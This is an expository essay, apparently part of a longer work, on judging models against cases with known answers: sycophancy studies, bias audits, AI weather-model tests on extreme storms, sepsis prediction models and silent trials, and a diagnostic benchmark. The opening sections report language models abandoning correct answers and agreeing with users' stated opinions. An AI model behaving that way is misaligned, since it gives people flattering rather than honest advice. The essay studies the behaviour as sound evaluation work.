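The person asking can introduce bias too. Officers who consult a chatbot often reveal their own view in the question, and language models tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. House-price software doesn't have this problem because it has no input for what the officer hopes to hear.

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, measured sycophancy on about 42,000 factual questions with known answers. They asked 14 models each question alone, then with a right or a wrong opinion from the user. After a wrong opinion, the models abandoned an average of 19.5% of the answers they had got right. After a right opinion, they corrected 52.8% of the answers they had got wrong. Larger models kept their right answers more often, but all 14 were affected.

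The phrasing made a considerable difference. When the user wrote "we think" and asked what "we" thought the answer was, a wrong opinion cut accuracy from 57% to 28%. Seo and colleagues caution that this wording may have turned the task into continuing a story. Claims of expertise mattered little, although earlier research had found them influential.

Paired questions can also test for bias in choices with no right answer. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow, and asked each question once for each option. Asking about both options cancels out any preference the model has for one of them. Saying that one had settled on a name raised agreement by an average of 24 percentage points compared with a neutral question. But ending a sentence with "right?" lowered agreement in many newer models, and "maybe?"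 drew more agreement than "right?" in 103 of the 106.

The size of these effects depends on which question is used as the neutral baseline. "Is Luna the better choice?" got a yes 48% of the time, and "Should I go with Luna?" 71%. Adding "right?" lowered agreement by 7 points for the first question and by 17 for the second. A tester who used only one baseline could easily misjudge how agreeable a model is.

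Telling the chatbot not to flatter doesn't reliably work, and *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) found that it can make the problem worse. It is safer for the officer to leave their own estimate out of the question, and to ask in separate conversations whether $400,000 is too high and whether it is too low. If both answers are yes, the chatbot is biased toward agreeing, and its answers tell the officer nothing about the house.

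Agreeable advice does not always mislead people. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices in 30 kinds of task, some after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together than those without a chatbot, probably because the advice also contained useful information. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the gap to widen.

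### Testers who look for what they expect

Testers can mislead themselves, however the questions are worded, by testing only the cases they suspect. Suppose an officer suspects that the software undervalues farmhouses, tests 20 of them and finds 12 undervalued. This doesn't show that the software treats farmhouses differently, because the officer tested no town houses and the software may undervalue 60% of those too.

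Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, with a chatbot supplying another example after each guess. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most first guesses in this classic puzzle are too narrow, such as "numbers that go up by two". If the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12 to someone who has guessed "up by two", the example fits both rules, so the person gains confidence without learning which rule is right.

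Of the people who used an ordinary chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who got random examples and 14.1% of those who got examples chosen to contradict the guess. The officer could therefore draw houses at random from all types before concentrating on farmhouses.

Expecting bias can also keep testers searching until they find some. Fischer's *Interrogating RoBERTa* describes how the research group IQT Labs tested whether RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, could pick out names in novels. The testers replaced the characters' names with names from other languages and expected the model to do worse. It did well on most of the new names, which one tester admitted was frustrating at first. After trying more than a dozen languages, the testers found that the model did worse on names in Saisiyat, a language of northern Taiwan.

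One bad result among that many could have been luck, but the team followed it up. Adding a few Saisiyat letters to other names made the model worse at recognising them, and adding "son" to a Spanish name made it better. Those experiments are much stronger evidence than the original drop because they tested an explanation on new inputs.

### What ordinary users notice

Specialists can only test the features they think of. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021) argues that people who use a system daily can find harmful behaviour that organised audits miss, even if they know nothing about how it works. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) reports that users often spot serious problems quickly once a system is in use.

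*WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool to help users find harmful results from AI systems. In a study, 45 university students used it to examine the image generator Stable Diffusion. Of the 164 reports they wrote, 74% compared images from different prompts. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until they appeared beside those of "Indian people", which were clearly better in quality. A specialist could have made the same comparison, but would have had to think of it first. Deng and colleagues also cite a study in which disabled people reviewed generated images and noticed that most showed disabled people as sad, lonely wheelchair users.

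The students also had blind spots. Of the labels they used for affected groups, 37% were about race and 32% about gender, and nobody reported on combinations such as education and disability. No team of specialists searched the same system for comparison, so the study shows that users find real problems but not how many of those problems specialists would have missed.

Users are less dependable at judging which problems matter. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected everyday decisions in which AI agents chose differently depending on the race, gender or political views of the person they were playing, then asked 500 Americans which cases most deserved a review. Participants raised concerns that a simple measure of the gap would miss, such as a choice at a fishing tournament that made Native Americans seem unsociable. But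 two people who saw the same pair of cases picked the same one only 52.9% of the time, and some let a stereotype pass because they believed it. When female characters more often set off an alarm on seeing a stranger, one participant objected to the portrayal and another found it realistic.

The bank could therefore use customers' complaints to decide what to test. Two neighbours with identical flats who compare their estimates have nearly asked a paired question. If they suspect that the only difference was the owner's name, the staff can change the name on a few hundred other listings and count how many estimates rise and how many fall. They should leave the neighbours' flats out of the count, since the bank noticed those two only because their estimates differed.

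## A worked case in weather forecasting

Forecasters can check a forecast against the actual weather within days, so they collect known cases much faster than the bank can. They can also use well-tested physics to work out how the atmosphere should respond to changes that nobody has observed.

Traditional forecasts come from physics-based models, which divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. AI weather models learn from past records how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, usually 6 to 24 hours later. To predict further ahead, they use each forecast as the input for the next. Once trained, they run at least ten thousand times faster than physics-based models. Most learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by combining observations with a physics-based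 model. Testers often use ERA5 as the reference too, so a model that reproduces ERA5's errors can score well.

### Forecasting days that have already passed

The simplest test starts a model from the weather on a past date and compares its forecast with what followed. In *WP-MIP*, McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026) did this with models from 11 institutions, using 122 ten-day forecasts from 2024. They chose that year because developers had trained many of the AI models on data up to 2022 and fine-tuned them on somewhat later data. Starting the forecasts three days apart kept neighbouring ones from testing the same weather twice. The team compared the forecasts with estimates of the actual weather from five forecasting centres, because a centre's estimate tends to favour its own model.

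The main score was the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and reference. For temperature about 5.5 km up, ECMWF's physics-based model had a lower error than most other physics-based models. Several AI models based on the design of Google DeepMind's GraphCast had about the same error as ECMWF's physics-based model, and ECMWF's own AI model had a lower error still.

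A model can also lower this error by blurring its forecasts. Suppose 20 mm of rain falls on one town and none on the next. A forecast that predicts a realistic storm but puts the 20 mm on the wrong town has squared errors of 400 + 400 = 800. A forecast of 10 mm for each town has only 100 + 100 = 200, even though that drizzle never happened. The Chinese weather service's AI model had the lowest error after day seven, which McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues attribute to its smoothing away details it could not predict. By day ten, the winds in all the AI models varied too little at scales below about 2,000 km. A good score in this test is therefore much stronger evidence about large weather patterns than about small, violent ones.

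### Four experiments with known outcomes

A low error also doesn't show whether a model has learned how air moves or only which pattern usually follows which. Hakim and Masanam (2023) tested this in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* by disturbing the simulated atmosphere in four ways whose effects are well known from theory and observation. They used Pangu-Weather, a Huawei model trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017.

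To see the effect of a single disturbance, they needed a background that would otherwise stay still. They chose the average atmosphere for a season, but the model would normally turn that average into something else at the first step. They prevented this with the equation

x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

where x(t) is the state of the whole atmosphere at step t, N is Pangu-Weather, x̄ is the seasonal average, and f is a steady push that the experimenters can add. The bracket is the model's drift, meaning how far it moves the average atmosphere in one step. Starting from the average with no push gives

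x(t+1) = N(x̄) − N(x̄) + x̄ = x̄

so nothing changes. Suppose the average pressure at some place is 1,012 units and the model's next step would raise it to 1,013. The drift is 1, and the equation subtracts it at every step. If the model then forecasts 1,010 for a disturbed atmosphere, the corrected value is 1,009, and the disturbance has lowered the pressure by 3. The steady background is no evidence for the model, since the equation imposes it, but it makes any departure from the average easy to trace.

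Hakim and Masanam expected the model to fail. In the real atmosphere a local disturbance spreads at a limited speed, but nothing in the model's training prevented it from responding everywhere at once.

In the first experiment, the researchers warmed the air over the tropics around Indonesia by 0.1 °C a day. Theory predicts that winds will converge along the equator towards the western end of the warmed region, with a rotating circulation on each side of the equator. After 20 days the model showed both. A train of high- and low-pressure areas had also spread into the middle latitudes, and it was stronger in the winter hemisphere, as earlier research suggested it should be.

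The second experiment added a trough, an elongated area of low pressure high in the atmosphere, over the western North Pacific in winter. Such troughs often precede cyclones, which are storms that rotate around a centre of low pressure. Within two days a cyclone had formed at the surface to the east of the trough, and by day four the two were almost vertically aligned, as they are in a mature storm. The cyclone was much weaker when the trough was added to the average summer atmosphere instead.

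The third experiment tested how wind adjusts to pressure. Outside the tropics, the Earth's rotation deflects moving air, so wind tends to blow around an area of low pressure instead of straight into it. Hakim and Masanam created an area of low pressure about 5.5 km up without the winds that normally accompany it. An hour later, air was flowing towards the low at about 5 metres per second. After three hours it was moving at about 10 metres per second and had turned clockwise, and after six hours it was blowing almost entirely around the low. That timing is consistent with the strength of the deflection at that latitude. At the equator, where the deflection disappears, the wind turned more slowly.

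In the last experiment, the researchers added weak areas of low pressure to the model's tropical Atlantic in late summer. Lows less than about 5 hectopascals (hPa) below their surroundings did not intensify, while deeper ones grew quickly into hurricanes and followed a familiar path to the northwest. For scale, average pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hPa. Hurricanes get their energy from condensing water vapour, so removing all moisture made a good positive control. Even a strong initial low decayed without moisture.

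The wind adjustment is probably the most persuasive of the four results, because such an unbalanced state rarely occurs in weather records. The hurricane result is easier to explain as a learned pattern, since the training data contained 39 Atlantic hurricane seasons. Hakim and Masanam judged the agreement qualitatively and did not run the same experiments on a physics-based model. Their results are therefore evidence that Pangu-Weather responds in the right way, but they don't show whether the size of its responses is accurate.

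Running an AI model and a physics-based model on the same case can show whether the AI model gets the size of an effect wrong. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) tested AI models on the band of moist air that brought extreme rain to California's Oroville Dam in 2017, placing it in warmer and cooler climates and using a physics-based model's results as the reference. Under the larger of the two climate changes, two of the AI models lost nearly all the effect of the change within 24 hours. Under the smaller one, the AI models responded more weakly than the physics-based model, especially over land.

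### Storms stronger than any in the training data

The most important open cases in forecasting are events worse than any on record, for which nobody has a reference answer in advance. These are a kind of gray swan, an event that is physically possible but has not yet been observed. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) imitated this situation by removing strong storms from a model's training data and then testing it on similar storms.

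The storms were tropical cyclones, known as hurricanes in the Atlantic and typhoons in the western Pacific. Meteorologists rank them by wind speed from Category 1 to Category 5, and stronger storms generally have lower pressure at the centre. The team trained 25 copies of the AI model FourCastNet on different versions of the ERA5 data and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

| Training data, 1979 to 2015 | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
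|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, strong cyclones kept | About the same |
| Category 3 to 5 cyclones removed everywhere | Much too weak |
| Category 3 to 5 cyclones removed from one ocean | In between, for storms in that ocean |

To remove strong cyclones everywhere, the team cut from the training data every moment at which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa. Copies trained on the remaining data rarely forecast a pressure below 980 hPa, although the pressure in the real storms fell below 970 hPa. When the team started a forecast from a storm that was already stronger than any in the training data, these copies predicted that it would weaken. A forecaster using them would have seen a forecast of a moderate hurricane, with no sign that anything was wrong.

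Ordinary tests could not have revealed this problem, because the copies trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones.

The result for a single ocean is more encouraging, because it means that a model can learn something about hurricanes from typhoons. But large storms outside the tropics did not help, even though they stayed in the training data throughout and can have equally low pressure. They grow by a different mechanism, and success carried over only between storms that work in a similar way.

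Sun and colleagues also checked whether wind and pressure were properly balanced near the centre of each forecast storm. The balance was wrong both in the copies trained on everything and in those trained without strong cyclones. The check therefore revealed a real fault, but it could not distinguish the copies that forecast strong storms fairly well from those that failed completely. The study covered only one fairly early model and one type of extreme weather, though the researchers expect similar models to have the same weakness.

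### A record in Dubai

On April 16, 2024, a storm flooded Dubai. According to ERA5, 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 km across, while the maximum in the training data for the area was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examined how well AI models forecast the storm. GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model AIFS both forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead, and GraphCast forecast over 40 mm eight days ahead. A third model, FuXi, forecast less than 33 mm five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead. The case shows that AI models can sometimes forecast such events, but not that they do so better than physics-based models, because ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm accurately.

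The models may have extrapolated from weaker storms around Dubai, or they may have learned from similar storms that brought as much rain to other places, a process the researchers call translocation. To find out which, they trained GraphCast further on data in which no similar storm outside the Dubai area produced more than 30 mm in 12 hours. They left Dubai's own records unchanged. The new version still placed the storm correctly, and its accuracy on global weather hardly changed, but its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm.

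This is good evidence that GraphCast's forecast depended on heavy rain elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate, because training on capped data may have taught it that such storms stop at 30 mm. Retraining from scratch without the heavy storms would be a cleaner test, but Sun and colleagues considered it too expensive.

GraphCast also underpredicted heavy rain of a kind that its training data did contain. Five similar storms elsewhere between 2020 and 2023 produced 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. Five days ahead, GraphCast forecast only 30 to 60 mm, even though it had trained on storms with up to 126 mm. The same blurring that lowers its average error is probably part of the cause.

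The 2026 review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* points out that weather that breaks a record at one location is not necessarily new to a model trained on the whole world. To tell whether a case is unlike anything the model was trained on, a tester has to look at all of the training data.

### Records and single-valued forecasts

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about AI in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. Extremes are rare, so they contribute little to average scores, like the few farmhouses in the bank's test.

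Most early evidence of this kind came from deterministic forecasts, which give one value for each place and time. Suppose the local record is 40°C, and Friday has a 30% chance of reaching 42°C and a 70% chance of reaching 36°C. A model trained to minimise squared error will forecast the average:

0.3 × 42 + 0.7 × 36 = 37.8°C

That model will not forecast a record, however well it has learned the odds of one. A single run of a physics-based model produces one possible outcome for Friday, which may be a record. Counting missed records therefore makes the physics-based model look better, even if both models contain the same information about the risk.

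*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) tried to remove this difference by judging how much information each single-valued forecast gave about the chance of an extreme event. GraphCast and FuXi did better than ECMWF's physics-based model in most settings, and the ranking changed little for record-breaking events.

A more direct solution is to use probabilistic models, which produce many forecasts, called an ensemble, to show the range of possible outcomes. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared such models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The AI models were clearly better in every region and at every forecast length tested, and missed fewer records. Measurements from weather stations confirmed the result, which makes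 errors in ERA5 an unlikely explanation. *Beyond the record* (2026) found the same advantage for most weather variables it examined, even for values beyond local records.

These results considerably weaken the claim that AI models fail on record-breaking weather. They do not settle how well the models forecast an event stronger than anything similar in the entire training set, because many local records, like the Dubai storm, have precedents elsewhere.

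### Probabilistic forecasts of 178 tropical cyclones

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test of probabilistic models on cyclones. It compares Google DeepMind's GenCast and FGN, and NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The test used 125 cyclones from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025, all of which reached at least Category 1. Each model produced about 50 forecasts per storm, covering 15 days and starting around 12 hours before the first recorded wind measurement.

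Earlier studies usually measured the distance between the real storm and the ensemble's average position, which can mislead when the forecasts split. If half of them predict that a hurricane will hit Florida and half that it will head out to sea, the average position may be one that none of them predicts. Chalumeau and colleagues instead converted the predicted positions into a probability map and checked how much probability each model had assigned to the storm's actual position.

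| Storms | AI model | Share of storms it placed better than the physics-based ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 (106 scored) | GenCast | 68% |
| 2021–2023 (106 scored) | FourCastNet 3 | 58% |
| 2025 (41 scored) | FGN | About 90% |
| 2025 (41 scored) | GenCast, operational version | 78% |

In 2025 both AI models improved on the physics-based ensemble by a larger percentage near cyclones than worldwide. If good average scores had been hiding a general failure around extremes, the improvement should have been smaller near cyclones. FGN also did best at locating the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure, once the team had corrected for overall errors in strength.

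Both AI models tended to underestimate the strongest winds, at least for short and medium forecast lengths, whereas the average error of the physics-based ensemble stayed below 10%. The AI ensembles also covered too narrow a range, so the real wind too often fell outside all their forecasts. A planner could therefore have a good idea of where the storm would go and still underestimate how damaging it might be.

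Even so, the forecast storms largely kept the relationship between wind and pressure found in real cyclones, where stronger winds go with lower central pressure. The rank correlation between the two, which would be −1 if pressure always fell as wind rose, was −0.88 in the reference data, −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast. FGN's result is surprising because its training scored wind and pressure separately and never directly rewarded getting the combination right.

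The weak winds may come partly from the training data. ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, and FGN and GenCast forecast strengths close to ERA5's even after their developers fine-tuned them on better data. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this resemblance does not prove the cause. AI forecasting can evidently avoid the problem, though. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that also learned from a database of historical cyclones. On storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, strength and size were as good as those that leading operational models made at least a day later.

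The comparison of the 178 storms has some gaps. The location scores leave out 31 storms for which too few forecasts contained an identifiable cyclone. The team tested only cyclones that formed, so the results do not show how often a model predicts one that never appears. Chalumeau and colleagues also cite another benchmark, TCBench, in which an American physics-based ensemble predicted storm paths better than the AI ensembles did. All three AI models had trained on years with many strong cyclones. Their success changes the evidence about extremes in general, but it does not contradict the finding that FourCastNet could not forecast storms of a strength absent from its training data.

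### The missing butterfly effect

Testers have also found unphysical behaviour in models that forecast well. Meteorologists often use "the butterfly effect" to mean that very small errors grow especially fast, a stricter sense than the everyday one that small causes can have large consequences. The errors grow this fast because they multiply in small, quick processes such as individual clouds and then spread to larger ones. Each improvement in the starting measurements therefore adds less forecasting time than the one before.

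In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) started groups of forecasts from almost identical states and measured how quickly they diverged. In physics-based models, the tiniest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the AI models, small and large differences grew at the same steady rate. If errors doubled every two days whatever their size, making the starting measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend forecasts by about 20 days, which conflicts with the usual theory of how far ahead weather can be predicted.

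The team also trained models to run backwards, from today's weather to yesterday's. This should be practically impossible with a physics-based model, because processes such as friction, which smooth out differences as time moves forward, amplify errors when time is reversed. Yet an AI model trained on ERA5 gave useful estimates of the weather up to 6.5 days in the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future.

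Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both oddities to the training data, which leave out small and fast processes. The AI models learn the average effect of those processes on large weather patterns, but not the rapid error growth that comes with them. In their view, this omission is also a major reason the forecasts are so accurate.

Pangu-Weather offered a way to test the idea because it has four separate networks, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour network lacked the butterfly effect and gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The 1-hour network came much closer to showing the effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is confounded because the 1-hour network takes 24 times as many steps and can add a new error at each one. Better evidence comes from a simplified mathematical atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, where the team could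 train identical networks on data of varying completeness. Networks trained on the complete data showed rapid error growth, and their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times less accurate than those of networks trained on the least complete data.

Pangu-Weather had passed all four of Hakim and Masanam's experiments, so a model can respond realistically to a large disturbance but unrealistically to a tiny one. Someone who only wants next week's forecast may even benefit from the missing effect, but the model could badly mislead a researcher who used it to estimate how much forecasts would improve with better measurements.

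### Searching for storms that have not happened

Hakim and Masanam wanted to know whether Pangu-Weather's physics was realistic because they thought researchers could use a fast AI model to try out many ideas about the atmosphere, then check the most promising ones with a slow physics-based model. In *Gray Swan Factory* (2026), Hakim and Agrawal used a fast model in this exploratory way to look for dangerous storms that could have happened but did not.

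Their example was Hurricane Sandy, which in 2012 turned sharply west and struck the East Coast of the United States. They asked whether Hurricane Fiona, which in 2022 travelled north to Canada, could have done the same if the weather two days earlier had been slightly different. Leaving out a term that suppresses noise, their method minimises

(forecast at Sandy's landfall − target)² + α × (average squared change to the starting weather)

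The first part is small when a deep storm arrives where Sandy did. The second penalises large changes to the starting weather, and α sets the weight of that penalty. The computer calculates which small changes would bring the forecast closer to the target, makes them, and repeats this 1,000 times.

With the real starting weather, the model predicted that Fiona would move towards Canada with a central pressure of 976 hPa. With the altered weather, the storm turned west and reached the coast at 919 hPa, considerably lower than Sandy's 940 hPa. Most of the effect came from changing a trough in the jet stream, the band of fast winds high above the middle latitudes, and little from changing the hurricane itself. The same method produced Sandy-like storms from four other hurricanes.

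Hakim and Agrawal checked the result with two finer-grained versions of the model, which put the altered Fiona in nearly the same place, at 927 and 929 hPa. They also found that the trough was about as cold as any that weather balloons had measured over Virginia at that time of year. But none of their 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar size came close to the altered storm. The search can therefore find an outcome that is possible in the model, but it can't show how likely that outcome is.

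A comparison with the known storm is less reassuring, because the model's grid was too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane. For most of the two days, it gave the real Fiona a pressure of about 985 to 990 hPa, when the observed value was 930 to 935. Hakim and Agrawal acknowledge that this may be why the surrounding weather seemed to matter more than the hurricane. They also used NeuralGCM instead of Pangu-Weather, the model in the 2023 experiments. NeuralGCM solves physical equations and uses machine learning to correct the result. Pangu-Weather's success therefore supports the results for the new storms only indirectly, and those results still need to be checked with a detailed physics-based model, as Hakim and Masanam had recommended.

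*AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) shows why that second check is worth making. The team wanted to know how often very rare heatwaves occur in a simplified physics-based model, which they could run 50,000 times to get reference answers. An AI model trained on 100 years of that model's output misjudged the frequency even of heatwaves that occur about once a decade. The team then used the AI forecasts only to decide which runs of the physics-based model to continue. With 400 parallel runs, this gave accurate frequencies for far rarer heatwaves. However, the reference answers describe the simplified model and may not match the real climate.

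Agreement between two calculations made with one AI model is weaker support. *Conditional Tropical Cyclogenesis Rates via Rare-Event Sampling in a Neural Weather Emulator* (Schreck, Chapman and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to estimate how often hurricanes would form from 98 sets of starting conditions in 2022. Two ways of calculating the rate with this model agreed closely, with an average ratio of 1.03, but an error in the model could distort both equally, as the paper acknowledges.

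### What the known cases predicted and what they missed

Good scores on past weather correctly suggested that AI models would predict cyclone tracks well. Large-scale winds mostly steer these storms, and such winds are common in the training data even when the storm is exceptional. The 2023 experiments were also broadly right about physical structure, since later models reproduced the link between a cyclone's wind and its pressure. Because the later tests used newer models with different designs, this result supports the general approach more than it confirms a prediction about any one model.

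The same scores did little to reveal errors in cyclone strength, because cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of the points on a global grid and blurring a storm can reduce the average error. Hakim and Masanam's experiments could not reveal these errors either, because they tested whether hurricanes grew, not whether they grew to the right size. A tester could have found the errors by sorting past cyclones by category and comparing the forecast winds with measured ones.

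The failure on storms stronger than any in the training data was harder to anticipate. Finding it required retraining a model without the strong storms, and each of the 25 copies took about a week to train on four powerful processors. Most users of a weather model cannot do that, but they can check whether its training data contain a comparable storm.

Tests on known cases also made AI models look less capable than they could be. Much of the early evidence on record-breaking weather came from models that could only give a single value, so it was a poor guide to how models that could give a range would perform. A forecasting office that had rejected all AI models on that evidence would have missed better forecasts of cyclone paths in 2025.

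## A worked case in medicine

A hospital usually learns within days or months whether a prediction about a patient was right, so it can steadily collect known cases for testing a model. But a warning about a patient prompts doctors to act, and their action can change the outcome that would have shown whether the warning was right. Hospitals can limit this problem by testing the model first on the records of past patients, then on current patients without showing staff its predictions, before letting staff use it under supervision.

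### From old records to the ward

Suppose a hospital is considering a vendor's software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. The hospital first runs the software on the records of last year's patients, whose outcomes it already knows. In a few days, the hospital can test the software on tens of thousands of patients, enough to check many wards and age groups separately, and find out whether it works as well on the hospital's patients as on the vendor's.

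The main risk is a form of leakage in which the record of a finished hospital stay contains facts that nobody knew during the stay, such as a diagnosis code that a clerk entered after the patient went home. Old records don't always show when staff learned each fact.

In a silent trial, the hospital runs the model on current patients but hides the output from the people treating them. This tests the model against late laboratory results, missing blood pressures and new equipment such as a recently bought scanner. The hospital also learns how many alerts a typical shift would bring. Because nobody treating the patients sees the output, it cannot affect their outcomes, but the trial also cannot show how staff would respond to it.

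To find that out, the hospital needs the third step, in which staff on one ward might see the alerts while a senior clinician reviews each one. The hospital can then observe whether nurses ignore the alerts, whether doctors follow wrong ones, and whether patients do better. A model could predict sepsis perfectly and still not help patients if doctors always started antibiotics before the alert arrived.

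Published evidence is often too limited to replace a hospital's own tests. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 36 commercial AI products that analyse images of the eye. Seven had no peer-reviewed evidence, and eight had only one validation study. Of the 131 studies of these products, only 50 were independent of the manufacturer, and only 35 reported which software version they tested.

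### The Epic sepsis model

Epic sells the electronic record system that many American hospitals use, and hundreds of them adopted its model for predicting sepsis. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on past patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%).

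The model scored 0.63 for discrimination (how well it tells patients with sepsis from those without), on the same scale as the earlier collapsed-lung model, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. At the threshold the team examined, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 843 of the alerts were for patients with sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of those 843 patients.

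Later studies found similar results on average, but the results varied widely between hospitals. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of the model produced scores ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and compared the result with Epic's own figures. Epic has since released a second version, which *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested at four large American health systems.

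| Test | Size | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's own, first version | Three sites | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Wong and colleagues, first version | 38,455 stays | 0.63 |
| Three studies combined, first version | 922,754 in total | 0.65 |
| Four health systems, second version | 227,091 stays | 0.82 to 0.92 |

The second version seems much better at distinguishing patients who develop sepsis from those who don't, but most of its alerts are still false alarms. As in the search for life, this is hard to avoid when real cases are uncommon. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and a model raises an alert for 40 of them and for 10% of the other 950. It produces 95 false alarms, so about 70% of its 135 alerts are wrong. The study of the second version advises hospitals to test it locally, plan how staff will handle false alarms, and silence some alerts.

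A hospital comparing such figures should also check whether each study counted patients or individual scores. A sepsis model recalculates its score throughout a patient's stay, and many studies judge it by each patient's highest score. That shows whether the model ever flagged the patient, but a nurse looking at a single score wants to know how often a score like that is right.

### What silent trials have found

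*The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. The model scored 0.90 for discrimination on old records during development, but in a silent trial on current patients it scored 0.50, no better than chance. The team found that the infants' ages and the balance between left and right kidneys had changed, and that the images now came in a different format.

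After the team corrected these problems, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients. The team needed new patients for this test because it had used the first set to find the problems. The trial also showed that patients knew too little about how the model would affect their care, and the team took this into account when designing the final version.

Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 75 studies of this kind in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*. Researchers defined and ran silent trials in widely different ways. Most studies reported technical measures such as discrimination but often neglected how staff would work with the model. Melissa McCradden leads Project CANAIRI, an international group writing guidance for silent trials. In the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer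 AI use in medicine*, McCradden says such trials should eventually become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools.

A hospital can learn something about how nurses would respond to alerts while keeping the trial silent. It could show them a week of old alerts after the patients have gone home and ask which ones they would have acted on. The hospital also needs a rule for emergencies. If a researcher who can see the output notices a patient in danger whom the ward has overlooked, the researcher should warn the ward, and the hospital should record that the trial was no longer silent for that patient.

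### Microsoft's simulated patients

Most tests of medical language models stay at the first step, on cases with known diagnoses. On October 22, 2026, *Science* published a particularly ambitious one, of Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO. The system uses a language model to play a panel of doctors who suggest diagnoses, challenge each other and choose which tests to order. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main results:

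| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with reference materials | Physicians without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how the test on the journal's cases works. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model called the "gatekeeper" has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. Another language model, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one. When physicians graded 112 of the diagnoses, they disagreed with the judge on five, and in four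 of those they thought it was too strict.

The published cases often lacked results for tests that people ordered. At first the gatekeeper replied "Not Available", but this hinted that the test was irrelevant, so Nori and colleagues had it invent plausible results instead. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and found eight that might be problematic, none of which gave away the diagnosis.

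The system probably didn't get its high scores by memorising answers. In the earlier version, it did about as well on the 56 newest cases, most of which the journal had published after the models' training ended. The result is strong evidence that the system can work out a difficult diagnosis from a well-documented case. The system also beat the physicians on ordinary emergencies.

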